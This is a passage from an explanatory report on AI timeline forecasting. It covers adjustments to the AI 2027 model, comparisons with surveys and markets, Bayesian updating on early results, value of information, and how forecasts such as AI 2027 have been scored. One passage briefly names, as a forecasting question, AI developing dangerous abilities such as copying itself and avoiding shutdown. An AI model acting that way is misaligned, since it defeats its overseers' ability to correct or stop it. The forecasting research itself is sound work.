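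Lifland had also adjusted the output of the AI 2027 model towards later dates. The model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, and his own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. In August he made a smaller correction to the new model's output because the group had tested that model more thoroughly. Three months later, new evidence favoured earlier dates, and a correction towards later ones looked like a mistake.

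For the stages after the Automated Coder, the adjustments tend to go in the opposite direction. The model leaves out AI that designs and builds better chips, so Lifland shortens its estimate. Halstead caps the length of this period in most of his runs, but in a quarter of them he also sets a minimum of six months, in case some steps can't be sped up.

These published forecasts are therefore holistic judgements that start from a decomposed forecast. The forecasters choose the size of their adjustments by intuition, and the adjustments can be as large as the disagreements the model was supposed to settle. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians are more than two years apart even though they use the same equations.

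### Model dates beside surveys and markets

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review by the research organisation RAND, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power both centred on the 2030s, compared with 2047 in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The table adds the other forecasts. Many of the differences come from different definitions of success.

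| Forecast | Made in | What has to arrive | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model | 2020 | Transformative AI | about 2050 |
| Davidson's model | 2023 | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | early 2040s |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | AI that does every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI 2027 model | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 and 2028 |
| METR's simpler model | February 2026 | Automation of 99% of AI research | about 2032 |
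| Prediction markets, in RAND's review | early 2026 | AGI, variously defined | 2030s |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | spring 2026 | AI that does 90% of non-physical professional tasks | 2050 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

An AI that replaces programmers is an earlier stage than one that replaces everybody, so forecasts of 2027 for the first and 2050 for the second conflict less than they appear to. But the different definitions don't explain the whole gap. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a similar milestone, and the median expert gave only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming that such AI arrives this century.

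The institute's experts answered before METR's report came out. They also forecast what will happen, including delays, while the AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if companies go as fast as they technically can. The model also contains a feedback loop that survey respondents may not have considered. Anyone who expects the loop to be weak, or the last stage to need slow work outside the laboratory, has a reason to stay closer to the survey's forecast.

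Surveys, markets and models are not very independent methods, because market traders and survey respondents read about the same new AI systems, and some of them have read the models. Their shared move towards earlier dates is therefore a weaker signal than the RAND review suggests, since the review treats the methods as independent. The review more convincingly warns that the field has almost no resolved forecasts with which to test any of these methods, and that nobody independent has validated the most influential models.

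### Which inputs proved wrong

Cotra's largest measurable error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected improvements to halve the computation needed every two to three years, but in 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that it had been halving about every eight months for language models. With that rate, the earlier sketch of her model gives growth of 2.4 doublings a year instead of 1.3, and 10³⁴ FLOP becomes affordable in about 2032 instead of 2042. The model also left out AI's help with research, which made its dates later still. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because AI that could automate research might soon lead to the remaining advances.

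Cotra's shorter-range forecast was also too cautious. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. The record was then about five hours, and extrapolating the old trend gave slightly less than 20 hours by year-end. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative.

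The AI 2027 group's forecasts were first too fast and then too slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, the figure was about 75%. One reason for the gap was that the group had overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers at the start. Their successor model then underestimated how much AI would speed up research by November.

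Some of the successor's known faults partly offset each other. Until August, it left out the time companies need to retrain a model before they can use a better algorithm, which made the later stages too fast. It still leaves out AI's effect on chip production, which makes them too slow. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to tell how much error remains.

The group's medians have moved a long way as a result. Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder was late 2029 at the start of 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and in August it moved again to November 2027. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts went from 2031 to 2035 during 2025, and a year later he gave such AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. Much of this movement was a response to real news, but a feedback loop increases the effect of news on the forecasts,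 because a slightly faster pace today also implies faster progress in every later stage. The next measurement could move the dates just as far, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

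## Checking a forecast against early results

The AI Futures Project could revise its dates every few months because it could keep checking parts of its forecasts against results. The advantage people most often claim for decomposed forecasts is that anyone can check the parts years before the whole.

Outcome feedback on early stages helps a forecaster predict when the technology will arrive, since a delay in one stage usually means a later arrival. It also helps everyone judge whether the forecaster is too hasty or too cautious.

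Even after a clear result on one part, a forecaster must still judge how much to revise the others. Suppose a forecaster expected one stage to take five years and the next to take ten, and the first took eight. If the delay was bad luck specific to that stage, the total becomes 18 years. If the forecaster underestimates every stage by the same proportion, the second will take 16 years and the total becomes 24.

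### How far one result should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the forecast event will happen ÷ chance of the result if it won't)

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2045, or odds of 40 to 60. The early test is whether any robot can clean an unfamiliar house by 2030. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of this if human-level AI will arrive by 2045, and a 30% chance if it won't. If a robot passes, the forecaster multiplies the odds by 60/30, which makes them 80 to 60, and the forecast rises to 57%. If none does, the forecaster multiplies the original odds by 40/70, and the forecast falls to 28%.

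The next table repeats the calculation for other early results, always starting from 40%.

| Chance of the result if human-level AI arrives by 2045 | Chance if it doesn't | Forecast if the result happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 44% | 35% |
| 60% | 30% | 57% | 28% |
| 60% | 6% | 87% | 22% |
| 95% | 30% | 68% | 5% |

A result that was likely whether or not human-level AI arrives by 2045 barely changes the forecast, as the top row shows. The bottom row describes a stage that is nearly required. Missing it almost rules out human-level AI by 2045, but completing it raises the forecast only to 68%, because other stages remain.

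The forecaster's 40% could have been a purely holistic judgement, because the update needed only one nearby event and two conditional probabilities, not a list of stages. Those two probabilities are guesses, so it is wise to write them down before the result is known, when the forecaster is less tempted to skew them.

A forecaster can also work out in advance how much a test is likely to teach. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use a standard measure called the value of information. It starts from the uncertainty in a probability p, counted in bits:

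H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If q is the chance that the early result happens, the value of information is the average fall in uncertainty:

value = H(p) − q × H(forecast if it happens) − (1 − q) × H(forecast if it doesn't)

In the robot example, q is 42%, and the value is 0.971 − 0.42 × 0.985 − 0.58 × 0.850, or about 0.064 bits. So a test that will move the forecast by 12 or 17 points removes only about 7% of the uncertainty on average.

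### Finding questions worth checking

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for more informative early questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three skilled general forecasters. The interviewers asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. Some of these events depended on earlier ones, so the answers formed a tree.

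The researchers turned the events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, judged how likely each event was and how much either answer would change their view of how likely extinction is. For comparison, they judged ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. Of the 13 interview questions in the full comparison, nine scored higher than all ten platform questions. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

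The platform questions were easy to beat, because people had written them out of interest in the topics and not as clues about extinction. A score nine times as high as theirs can also still be low. The best interview question resolving by 2030 asked whether AI systems would deprive many people of things like bank accounts or a vote. It scored 3.55% of the maximum possible value of information. A platform question on brain emulation scored 0.23%, and one on machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%.

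These scores also measure how far people expect to change their minds. Nobody knows yet whether they will, or whether the change would make them more accurate. It can even be unclear whether an early result should raise or lower a forecast. Experts in the study thought extinction more likely if AI had deprived people of basic rights. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar group about AI incidents that killed many people, the group thought such incidents would make extinction less likely, mostly because society might respond. Forecasting arrival dates is difficult for the same reason, since an alarming advance could be a sign of fast progress and also lead governments to slow it down.

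In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether early results could settle a disagreement. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was initially 0.10% among eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 25% among eleven concerned experts. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts.

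They also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But for a typical pair of opponents 22.7 percentage points apart, the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points on average.

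The institute points out that people would already disagree less if they could expect a single question to remove most of their disagreement. A forecast is an average of what the forecaster would predict after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is. In the robot example, a 42% chance of moving to 57 and a 58% chance of moving to 28 average to about 40, the current forecast. The forecaster can therefore expect the forecast to change, but not to rise or fall on average.

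Both projects concerned catastrophe, so only part of this carries over to arrival dates. The two sides barely disagreed about arrival, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned experts 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. Early results are probably better evidence about arrival than about extinction, because a catastrophe also depends on the AI's goals and how people respond. Asking about progress in AI abilities did little to test the two sides' disagreement, but it could be a strong test for people who disagree about dates. Asking experts what would change their minds should also work for arrival dates, although nobody has shown that it does.

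### Whether AI forecasters know what their forecasts depend on

Interviewing experts is slow, so researchers have tested whether AI can choose the questions. Dai and colleagues gave eight models 293 questions from Polymarket, along with recent news. For each question, the model had to write a sub-question that would resolve within a given 30-day window. An informative answer should move the market price when it comes out, so the researchers compared the average price over the 24 hours before and after. The best model scored 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for moments picked at random. More capable models did better, but the market moved little even when the best model's sub-questions resolved.

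In their October 2026 study, Reber and colleagues gave a model three scouting reports on each team in a basketball game and asked it to list the facts it predicted its forecasts would disagree on. The model then forecast the game nine times from those reports. The researchers compared every pair of forecasts and listed the actual disagreements. They took 25 items from each list, grouped equivalent items, and counted the groups that contained items from both lists.

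Only 13.4% of the groups did, compared with 39.2% when the researchers kept the groups but shuffled the labels showing which list each item came from. On the 15 Metaculus events, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%.

The shuffle shows how much two lists would overlap if both came from the same pool, so a "worse than random" result means that the lists cover different things. It doesn't mean that a model would do better by naming sub-questions at random. Part of the difference came from vague predictions. When the researchers asked for more specific ones, the gap on the basketball games shrank from 24.7 points to 16.4.

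The study has other limits. The basketball forecasts came from small models, and on Metaculus the model that made the predictions hadn't seen the web pages that the forecasts drew on. Another AI program decided which items matched, and nobody compared its decisions with people's. Every sub-question counted equally, so the models may have missed only minor ones. Reading a single finished forecast came much closer to the shuffled figure (18.8% against 25.1%), which suggests that a forecaster could make several complete forecasts first, see where they differ, and then decide what to watch.

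### How AI 2027 has been scored

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, is the best-known long-range AI forecast with enough dated steps to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026.

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
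| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | about $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI was, by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

Their overall figure of about 65% of the predicted pace gives each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of those 15 were about computing power, which they considered less important than what AI can do. METR's time horizon results matched a central run of the group's own model, but progress was at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against a graph the group had published, which contained an error.

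By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress had caught up, because the group had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among the clearest misses. The largest error was now in the prediction of public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey the group used. The scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group had seen no sign of this.

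Other people's scores are harder to interpret. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, followed 53 predictions and in April 2026 rated 27 of them as confirmed, ahead or on track. That is 51% of all the predictions but 87% of the 31 with a clear verdict, because 13 others were only "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. It also found that most predictions about abilities were running late, while those about security and politics were often early.

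Scorers disagree about whether the main example of an early arrival was early. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and that this ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. The tracker matched this to a passage about early 2027 and counted it as about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matched it to a passage about late 2025, which would make it a few months late.

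FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had worked on the scenario's timelines and expected slower progress. Its reviewer found many parallels with real events "scarily close" but admitted that a story is hard to score. In one loose parallel, the reviewer compared the scenario's companies sidelining employees who sympathised with AI safety to the US government blacklisting Anthropic.

A delay of a month can also be a sizable error when the forecast looked only a few months ahead. The AI-2027 scenario predicted that AI would reach a certain computer-use score in August 2025, about four months after publication. *Checking in on AI-2027* called the scenario "remarkably accurate" because AI nearly reached that score in late September, but being a month late meant progress was at least 20% slower than predicted.

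Scorers could limit their own discretion by saying beforehand what would change their verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for an earlier essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It also helps to compare a scenario with other forecasts from the same time. Both AI 2027 and the entrants in a 2025 forecasting survey were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, but only the entrants underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

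### Whether early hits support the later steps

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the grades to adjust the rest of the scenario. In AI 2027, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

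Stretching the whole scenario by one factor assumes that the later steps will be late for the same reasons as the early ones, but the two parts rest on different arguments. The scenario's appendix, quoted in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, says the predictions up to 2026 were "heavily informed by extrapolating straight lines". The dramatic events of 2027 depend on the feedback loop in AI research. Correct predictions for 2025 are therefore mostly evidence for trend extrapolation.

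The 2025 results also do little to separate the scenario from its rivals. "AI as Normal Technology" is an essay arguing that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did. People from both camps co-wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, and all of them expected strong artificial general intelligence would probably not arrive before 2029. (The AI 2027 group has since moved to earlier dates.) If one camp gave a 60% chance to results like those of 2025 and the other gave 50%, the results belong in the top row of the Bayesian table and should raise a reader's confidence in the first camp's view from 40% to 44%. A stall in 2025 would have been more informative, because the feedback loop can't start until AI is good enough to help.

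Evidence about the loop itself should get much more weight, because the rest of the scenario depends on the loop. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. The group's November estimate of the speedup in AI progress, based on METR's investigation at Anthropic, was 1.7. This is the first early result about the loop, though the two measures are not identical and the November estimate is very uncertain.

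FutureSearch's reviewer seems to have given the forecast's early successes about the right weight. After a year of uncomfortable parallels between the forecast and real events, the company moved its own predicted date for an AI that outperforms the best programmers only from 2032 to 2031.

### Feedback without parts

Holistic forecasters can get feedback too, for example from other people. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a question separately and anonymously, without having to split it into parts. A coordinator shows them a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and they revise their own. After two or three rounds, the coordinator takes the average or median as the forecast.

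The experts' answers usually move closer together, but this shows only that they are more consistent, not that they are more accurate. Suppose five experts name 2035, 2040, 2050, 2070 and 2120, then change their answers to 2040, 2042, 2050, 2060 and 2080 after seeing each other's dates. The range shrinks from 85 years to 40, but the median stays at 2050. Delphi improves the forecast mainly when experts further from the truth move more than those close to it.

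Experiments suggest that Delphi often improves accuracy. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in 2001 and found 12 studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers, two in which they were less accurate and two ties. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. However, many of the participants were students, and many of the questions could be answered from an almanac. Experts on human-level AI may have no better-informed colleagues to move towards. Delphi also can't make up for a vague question, such as the one behind the 1964 forecast of "reliable" weather forecasts, which came from a Delphi study at RAND.

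The adversarial collaboration suggests that feedback from other people may not change anyone's mind much. Unlike in Delphi, participants argued openly and came from opposed camps. Yet both groups said it would be highly informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. If experts wait for each other in this way, a panel could stay wrong for years.

The other source is outcomes, which a holistic forecaster can get without a model of how AI develops, by also predicting near-term events. Benjamin Todd corrected two habits within a year of checking his AI forecasts. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers ten predictions made for the year and checked in August. One was that AI would fail to play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, and it already seemed wrong, since a model had finished one such game in about 50 hours. The State of AI Report, an annual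 review, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

Practice on one-year questions may not improve a forecast for 2060, because forecasters' short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their long-range views in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute will learn in 2030 which side of its adversarial collaboration better predicted the next few years of AI. The institute leaves open how much that result should change anyone's trust in each side's forecasts for 2100.
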